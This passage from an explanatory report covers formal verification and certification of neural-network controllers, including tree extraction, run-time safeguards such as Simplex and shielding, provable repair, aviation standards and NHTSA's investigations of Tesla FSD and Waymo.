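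The tree for the walking robot earned less than half of the network's reward, and Ringer and Tokic suspect the size limit was the cause. The lunar-lander tree did better than its teacher, perhaps because the simpler policy generalised better.

Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees by removing the branches that the controller used least, keeping a cut only if the average reward stayed high enough. In a version of the lunar lander with continuous commands, a tree with 32 leaves kept 78 percent of the network's reward. Pruning makes a tree easier to read but is risky for a safety controller, because emergency branches are also rarely used, and removing one may barely change the average reward over ordinary runs. Ringer and Tokic measured rewards and did not prove any safety properties.

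A tree with readable rules can still be hard to understand as a whole. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a person can trace which rules in a large VIPER tree led to an action, but can't work through the whole tree unaided. VIPER's trees are also sometimes larger than they need to be. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that other trees balance size and performance better.

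Programmatic policies extend the idea from trees to short programs in a restricted language. Some methods search for a program that imitates a network, and others train the program directly. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, the direct methods need carefully designed building blocks or a large language model's help with explanations. Bastani and colleagues note that networks outperformed an early kind of programmatic policy even on CartPole.

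### When does a proof about the tree cover the network?

Suppose an engineer runs VIPER on the faulty brake controller but collects driving data only on cool days, so no example has a temperature above 40 degrees. The extracted tree might well reproduce the handwritten routine, and a verifier could then prove that the tree satisfies the braking rule at every temperature from 0 to 50. That proof would be correct for the tree, but the network would still release the brakes at 41 degrees.

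If the tree replaces the network in the car, this isn't a problem, because the proof is about the controller that drives. If the network stays, the engineer needs a bound on how far the two can differ, and the proof needs a margin to cover that difference, as with rounding errors. For example, if their commands never differ by more than 0.2, the tree's command must be at least 3.2 to guarantee that the network's is at least 3, as the braking rule requires. For controllers that choose from a list, such as "left" or "right", there are no small differences, so the two must agree in every state that matters.

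In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) found that a high rate of agreement is a poor substitute for simulated drones. Five drones exchange messages while searching for three targets on a 20 × 20 grid. The decision trees extracted from their networks had about 1,800 tests each and agreed with the networks in 97.9 percent of the sampled states. The tool PRISM calculated the probability of various outcomes for the trees, and 16 of 18 properties met their targets. The calculated probability of a collision was 0.3 percent, against a limit of 1 percent.

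To transfer this result to the networks, Farooq and Iqbal derived a worst-case bound:

network's risk ≤ tree's risk + (number of steps × rate of disagreement).

With 200 steps and 2.1 percent disagreement, the added term is 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless. To keep the total below 1 percent, the tree and the network would have to disagree in no more than about one state in 29,000.

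Farooq and Iqbal instead simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes and measured a collision rate of 0.2 percent. This is good evidence for drones that start in random positions on this grid, but it is not a proof. Even the figures for the trees depend partly on sampling, because the model of how neighbouring drones behave comes from recorded runs.

An extracted tree can also have errors that the original network lacks. In simplified Pong, Z3 found a losing position for the tree that the network handled correctly. Bastani and colleagues add that they have no way of knowing whether the network has losing positions of its own.

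Engineers could use a network verifier to prove a bound on how much the tree and the network differ over the whole input range. But that requires analysing the network, which extraction was supposed to avoid. If the verifier can do this, it can probably check the braking rule directly. The extra work mainly makes sense if engineers want to prove many properties of the same controller.

### Reading the algorithm from the weights

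VIPER uses only a network's behaviour, whereas researchers in mechanistic interpretability study its internal calculations to try to learn how it works. On the brake controller, an analyst might conclude that h1 and h2 form a ramp and that h3 and h4 cancel. The analyst can then prove, without listing regions, that temperature has no effect by checking that h3 and h4 have equal biases and opposite weights.

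Jason Gross, Lawrence Chan and colleagues turned this kind of understanding into formal proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They studied small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list. Running a network on every possible list proves its accuracy exactly, but takes a lot of computation. A proof based on how the network works can be much shorter, but it gives a looser bound on accuracy. The more accurately the researchers understood the mechanism, the tighter the bound was.

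They found that small errors with no apparent structure were a major obstacle. If b is 40.001, h3 and h4 almost cancel, and the proof has to allow for a leftover of 0.004. A large network has many such leftovers, and adding up the worst case for each can give a bound too large to be useful. These proofs also concern average accuracy on a toy task, whereas a safety rule for a controller has to hold for every input it covers.

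### A written rule after the network

A safeguard doesn't require any understanding of the network. The braking rule can simply become part of the program:

```
1   u = network(d, v, t)
2   if v >= 6 and d <= 5 and not (u >= 3):
3       u = 3
4   send_to_brake(u)
```

Symbolic execution can treat the network's output as an unknown. If v is at least 6 and d is at most 5, either u is already at least 3 or line 3 sets it to 3. The proof is quick and holds for b = 40, for b = 41 and for a network with billions of parameters, so the temperature fault no longer affects whether this rule holds.

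The condition is "not (u >= 3)" rather than the more natural "u < 3" so that it also catches NaN ("not a number"), a special value that floating-point arithmetic can return after an undefined operation. Every comparison of NaN with a number is false, so the test "u < 3" would let NaN through to the brakes.

The guarantee covers only the situations the rule covers. At a closing speed of 5.9, the faulty controller still releases the brakes on a hot day, however small the gap. The rule also does not prevent the earlier crash, so a better safeguard has to take the car's motion into account.

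### Simplex and shielding

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s. It has three parts: a complex controller that normally runs the plant, a simple backup controller that engineers have proved safe, and a switching rule. The rule switches control to the backup before the plant can reach a state from which the backup could no longer keep it safe.

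For the brake example, the backup is full braking, u = 4. It can prevent a collision as long as the earlier barrier function h = d − v²/8, the gap left after full braking, is at least 0. Every half second, the switching rule predicts h for the next reading if the network's command goes through. If the prediction is negative, it applies full braking. Starting from the state that led to the crash, the sound controller now behaves like this:

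| Time (s) | Gap | Closing speed | Network's command | Predicted h | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.24 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 3.69 | 5.25 | 3.56 | 0.004 | 3.56 |
| 1.5 | 1.51 | 3.47 | 3.96 | −0.008 | 4 |
| 2.0 | 0.27 | 1.47 | 3.20 | collision | 4 |

The car stops 4 millimetres short of the other car. This is safe in the model but far too close on a real road, so an engineer would add a margin. If the rule requires h to stay at or above 1, the car stops with about 1.1 metres to spare.

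*Shielding* corrects individual actions without handing control to another controller. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning in 2018. If the plant has finitely many states, a program can compute the safe set. It starts with every state that isn't a failure, deletes any state in which every action could lead out of the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The shield then blocks any action that could lead out of the remaining set. In the first row of the table, a shield could raise the command from 0 to about 1.9, which is enough to keep h from going negative, whereas Simplex brakes fully.

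Both methods make the proof easier by leaving part of it until the vehicle is driving. VerSAILLE requires a verifier to show that the network stays inside a safe envelope in every state, whereas a run-time check only has to test the current command. But the check can't show in advance how often it will have to intervene. Farooq and Iqbal point out that shielding enforces constraints but doesn't verify the learned behaviour, and they recommend using run-time monitoring alongside verification.

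### Safeguards in flight

Aircraft provide the best-known examples. The Boeing 777 backs up its sophisticated flight-control software with simpler control laws based on those of the older 747. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. The complex controller in the F-16 is a person, but the switching rule doesn't depend on who or what is flying.

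Learned controllers flew with a similar arrangement in 2023, when they controlled the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch them off, but according to DARPA, the US defence research agency, the pilots never had to do so during the dogfights. This is encouraging evidence about the controllers, but it doesn't show whether the pilots could have switched them off in time.

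### Wrong models, cautious backups and abrupt switches

Like a closed-loop proof, a run-time safeguard needs a correct model of the plant and reliable sensors. If a wet road halves the braking force, the stopping distance at a closing speed of 8 doubles from 8 metres to 16, so the rule in the table would let the car get far too close. If the network and the switching rule share a camera that overestimates the gap, both will be wrong.

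Defenders of the approach reply that the model only has to describe the physical system under a simple backup controller, so engineers can make the model pessimistic. They can also give the switching rule its own sensor, such as a radar. Fewer things then have to work, but engineers still have to establish how wet the road can get and how large the radar's errors can be.

Worst-case assumptions can make a safeguard intervene too early. If the rule is always based on a wet road, it requires full braking from 16 metres on a dry one too, twice the distance necessary. Unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision, and drivers tend to turn off systems that annoy them. The designers of the F-16 system recognised this problem and ranked avoiding collisions below doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment, which leaves less room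 for errors in the map.

Switching can also cause harm directly. In the table, the command goes from 4 to 1.5 and back to 4 within a second and a half, which would be unpleasant for passengers and confusing for the driver behind. In some plants, rapid switching between two stable controllers can make the system unstable. Engineers can keep the backup in control for a minimum time, or prove safety for every sequence of switches. The brake example already has such a proof, because h can't become negative however often the controllers switch, but the proof doesn't make the ride smoother.

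The most basic requirement is a safe action to fall back on. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight can't, and a pump that stops delivering a drug may endanger the patient. When stopping is unsafe, the backup has to be a working controller that is simple enough to verify and good enough to rely on until a person or another system can take over.

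## How does certifying a learned controller differ from certifying written logic?

A developer gets a product certified by giving an authority enough evidence to accept that the product is safe. For aircraft software, much of this evidence shows what each line of the program is for and which tests have run it. A neural network can easily meet these requirements and still be unsafe, because its behaviour depends on its weights. Regulators are therefore writing rules about the training data, the training process and the finished network. Formal verification can supply some of the evidence about the finished network.

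### Tracing requirements

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires developers to link every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement. In the handwritten brake routine, the requirement "never command more than 4" is linked to lines 8 and 9, which cap the command. Checking the code against the requirements exposes the two inserted lines that release the brakes at 41 degrees, because no requirement mentions temperature.

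Nobody can draw such links for the weights of a trained network, because each term in the training loss influences all the weights. Many weights are also dispensable. Julian and colleagues, for example, removed 40 percent of the connections from their network. Such redundancy is an ordinary result of training, whereas the developer of a written program would have to explain why so much code made no difference.

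Engineers can still trace a requirement to the training examples that illustrate it, a term in the loss, and a property of the whole network that a verifier can check. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out what a new standard would need before developers could put learned components into safety-critical aircraft systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term *learning assurance* for the evidence that replaces line-by-line tracing, which covers the data, the training and the trained model.

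### Why one input covers all the code

DO-178C sets stricter test requirements for software whose failure would do more harm. At the strictest level, the tests must achieve *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC). A decision is the whole true-or-false expression in an if-statement, and its conditions are the separate comparisons inside it. The tests must make every decision come out both true and false, and show that each condition can change the result on its own.

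The safeguard that enforces the braking rule could contain the decision "v >= 6 and d <= 5". Three tests are enough:

| Test | v ≥ 6 | d ≤ 5 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 8, d = 3 | true | true | true |
| v = 4, d = 3 | false | true | false |
| v = 8, d = 9 | true | false | false |

The first two rows differ only in the speed condition, and the first and last rows differ only in the gap condition. A decision with ten conditions joined by "and" needs 11 tests, although it has 1,024 possible combinations.

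Developers have to derive the tests from the requirements, so coverage can reveal code that shouldn't be there. If they test the braking rule only at 20 degrees, the inserted line `u = 0` never runs. The coverage report then shows a gap, and somebody has to justify the line or remove it.

The program that runs a network has no such gap, because it performs every multiplication, addition and max for every input. Even if the compiler turns max into a branch, the input d = 3, v = 8 and t = 20 makes two of the brake controller's sums positive and two negative, so the branch goes both ways. The decision has only one condition, so this single test achieves full MC/DC. If each ReLU is written as its own if-statement, full MC/DC requires two tests. The pair that gave the faulty controller full neuron coverage is enough, and the controller passes both.

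### Repairing a fault

A programmer can repair the handwritten routine by deleting the two inserted lines. Comparing the old and new versions shows that nothing else changed, so only the tests that depend on those lines have to run again.

Developers usually repair a network by adding examples of the failure to the training data and training it further. This can change correct outputs for other inputs, since every input passes through the same weights.

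*Provable repair* calculates the new weights instead. If only the last layer changes, the ReLUs switch at the same inputs as before, and the command in each region is a linear function of the new weights. Linear programming can then find the smallest change that meets a requirement. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) extends this to earlier layers by using the old weights to determine which units are on and the new weights to compute the output.

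Suppose a tool repairs the brake controller with b = 41 and may change only the weights of h3 and h4, which are −4 and 4. Call the new weights w3 and w4. Under the braking rule, the ramp can be as low as 3, so the temperature terms must never subtract anything:

- At 41 degrees, h3 = 1 and h4 = 0, so w3 must be at least 0.
- At 50 degrees, h3 = 10 and h4 = 9, so 10w3 + 9w4 must be at least 0.

The smallest change raises w3 to 0 and leaves w4 at 4. The braking rule now holds at every temperature, but at 50 degrees the controller adds 36 to the command and brakes at full force on an empty road. If the engineer also requires that the command never exceeds 4, both weights must be 0, and temperature then has no effect.

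One of Sotoudeh and Thakur's repairs to an ACAS Xu network had a similar side effect, causing unwanted strong right turns. A repair's guarantee covers only the listed requirements, so the repaired network can still behave badly in ways the list doesn't rule out.

### Repeating the proof after retraining

A proof about a network's old weights doesn't cover its new ones, but for small networks engineers can run the verifier again. With the best tools, rerunning all the ACAS Xu problems from VNN-COMP 2025 takes less than six hours, so developers of such a network can repeat every proof after each change, much as programmers rerun their tests.

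For harder problems, a verifier can reuse some of its earlier work. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare et al., 2023) describes IVAN, a tool that saves the cases into which branch and bound divided the old problem, leaving out splits that helped little. For the sound brake controller, it would save the split at 40 degrees. After an update, it would recalculate the limits for the two cases and split a case further only if its limits were too loose. The saved cases only guide the search, so they can't cause a false proof.

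On average, IVAN was 3.8 times as fast as verifying from scratch on ACAS Xu and 2.4 times as fast on image classifiers. The speedup depends on the new network resembling the old one. A network retrained from fresh random weights may need quite different splits.

### Investigating Tesla's driving software

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. According to Tesla's release notes for version 12, a single end-to-end neural network replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code for driving on city streets. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating FSD's behaviour in glare, fog and airborne dust since October 2024.

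NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. It doesn't describe FSD as an end-to-end network, and the alleged defect is only that the system meant to detect poor visibility and warn the driver failed to do so. The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported that crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

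Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels had kept it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes some crashes may have gone unreported. An investigator can search written code for the condition that suppresses a warning, but Tesla had to search driving records to find the failures of a learned system, so any gaps in those records affected the investigation. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles, according to the Associated Press's *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026).

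A letter that the agency sent to Tesla in July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), gives a good idea of what an inspector can review when the logic is learned. For two versions of the visibility detector, it requests:

- the sizes of the training, validation and test sets;
- the number of examples that contain fog, glare or dust;
- the counts of correct detections, false alarms and misses;
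- the threshold that triggers a warning, and any changes to it;
- ten randomly chosen training examples for each condition.

NHTSA also asks Tesla to describe the software logic, as it could for any program. It asks how Tesla defines "regressions", a term that appears often in the company's internal documents, and requests any comparisons between versions. In ordinary software engineering, a regression is something that worked before a change and fails after it. The agency also asks what trade-offs Tesla saw when it reduced unnecessary braking, since a detector tuned to give fewer false alarms may miss more real fog.

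Outsiders can check much less. Nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's public page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. The researcher who traced Volkswagen's defeat device needed only a used control unit, because its code contained the conditions for switching modes. An outsider with the weights of a large driving network could not find such conditions as directly.

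Corrections are also hard to assess. In a separate investigation, NHTSA identified six crashes in which FSD entered an intersection against a red light. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there, according to the agency's account on the Center for Auto Safety's *2026 Tesla Model 3*. A fix at one intersection is poor evidence that FSD will behave correctly at another with similar signals. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) accordingly covers FSD's general ability to recognise and obey signals, signs and lane markings.

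A company can also update every vehicle without fixing the fault. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, recalled cars that could pass school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. It had updated all 2,895 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, according to RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026), but most of the reported incidents happened after that. NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update worked. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The agency has not yet determined the causes, so a learned component may or may not be responsible.

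### What is easier to certify in a network

Some certification evidence is easier to produce for a network than for a written program. A program can contain loops whose length depends on the input. It can also contain pointers, variables that hold memory addresses and can make the program overwrite the wrong data. The ACAS Xu networks need neither, and each performs 13,000 multiplications for every input in memory of a fixed size.

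Developers of flight software have to show that every calculation finishes before its deadline, which can be difficult when different inputs take different paths through the code. A network of this kind does almost the same work for every input, so its timing is easier to show. The timing evidence also remains valid after retraining if the hardware stays the same, because new weights don't change the number of operations.

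A small network can also be mathematically easier to verify than ordinary code. Because a ReLU network is linear in each region, a complete verifier can eventually decide whether a rule such as the braking rule holds. No tool can do that for every possible program with unlimited loops and memory. In competitions, the best network verifiers solved every ACAS Xu problem, while software verifiers left many C programs unsolved, although the two competitions use problems too different for a fair ranking.

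### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

Aviation authorities already accept formal proofs when certifying written code. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, explains how a developer can use formal analysis in place of some tests. The equivalent rules for learned components are less settled.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes the proposal as a general framework for AI that assists people (Level 1) or works together with them (Level 2). EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to each field of aviation. A controller that flies an aircraft without human oversight would fall outside both levels.

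EASA had already studied the role of proofs with the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace. Their report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023), examines formal methods mainly as a way to assess robustness, and concludes that the tools need to scale better and apply more widely. According to EASA, the project was meant to address learning-assurance objectives on the stability of the training algorithm and the trained model. In a presentation of the project, Collins Aerospace (2023) proposes formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance", meaning a way for developers to meet such objectives. The project's practical example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of equipment, not a controller.

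Proving that a controller is stable does not prove that it is safe. The faulty brake controller is stable around 45 degrees, where small changes in temperature don't affect the command, but its brakes don't work. A developer would also have to prove that the controller follows rules about which commands are correct. A later research project, MLEAP, dealt more directly with control by including ACAS Xu among its three test cases, according to EASA. EASA expects the project's final report, which covers representative data, generalisation and robustness, to support its rulemaking.

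The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has so far published principles and plans. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, released in 2024, distinguishes learned AI, whose weights stay fixed in use, from AI that continues to learn. Unmanned Airspace's *FAA’s initial roadmap for AI safety assurance* reports that the FAA acknowledged the industry lacked a method for assuring the safety of AI. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reviews current verification methods and finds that it is still uncertain how to certify such applications with confidence.

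Industry is writing a more detailed transatlantic standard, numbered SAE ARP6983 and EUROCAE ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Neither target date confirms that the standard has been published.

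For road vehicles, ISO has already published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), which describes properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that an AI system poses no unreasonable risk. It focuses on machine learning but doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail, so it leaves much of the choice of evidence to manufacturers. ISO's catalogue data lists the document as due for revision (stage 90.92) from February 2026. In March, ISO's entry for a proposed second part on general requirements had the code for an abandoned proposal, though the committee may have moved the work to another project.
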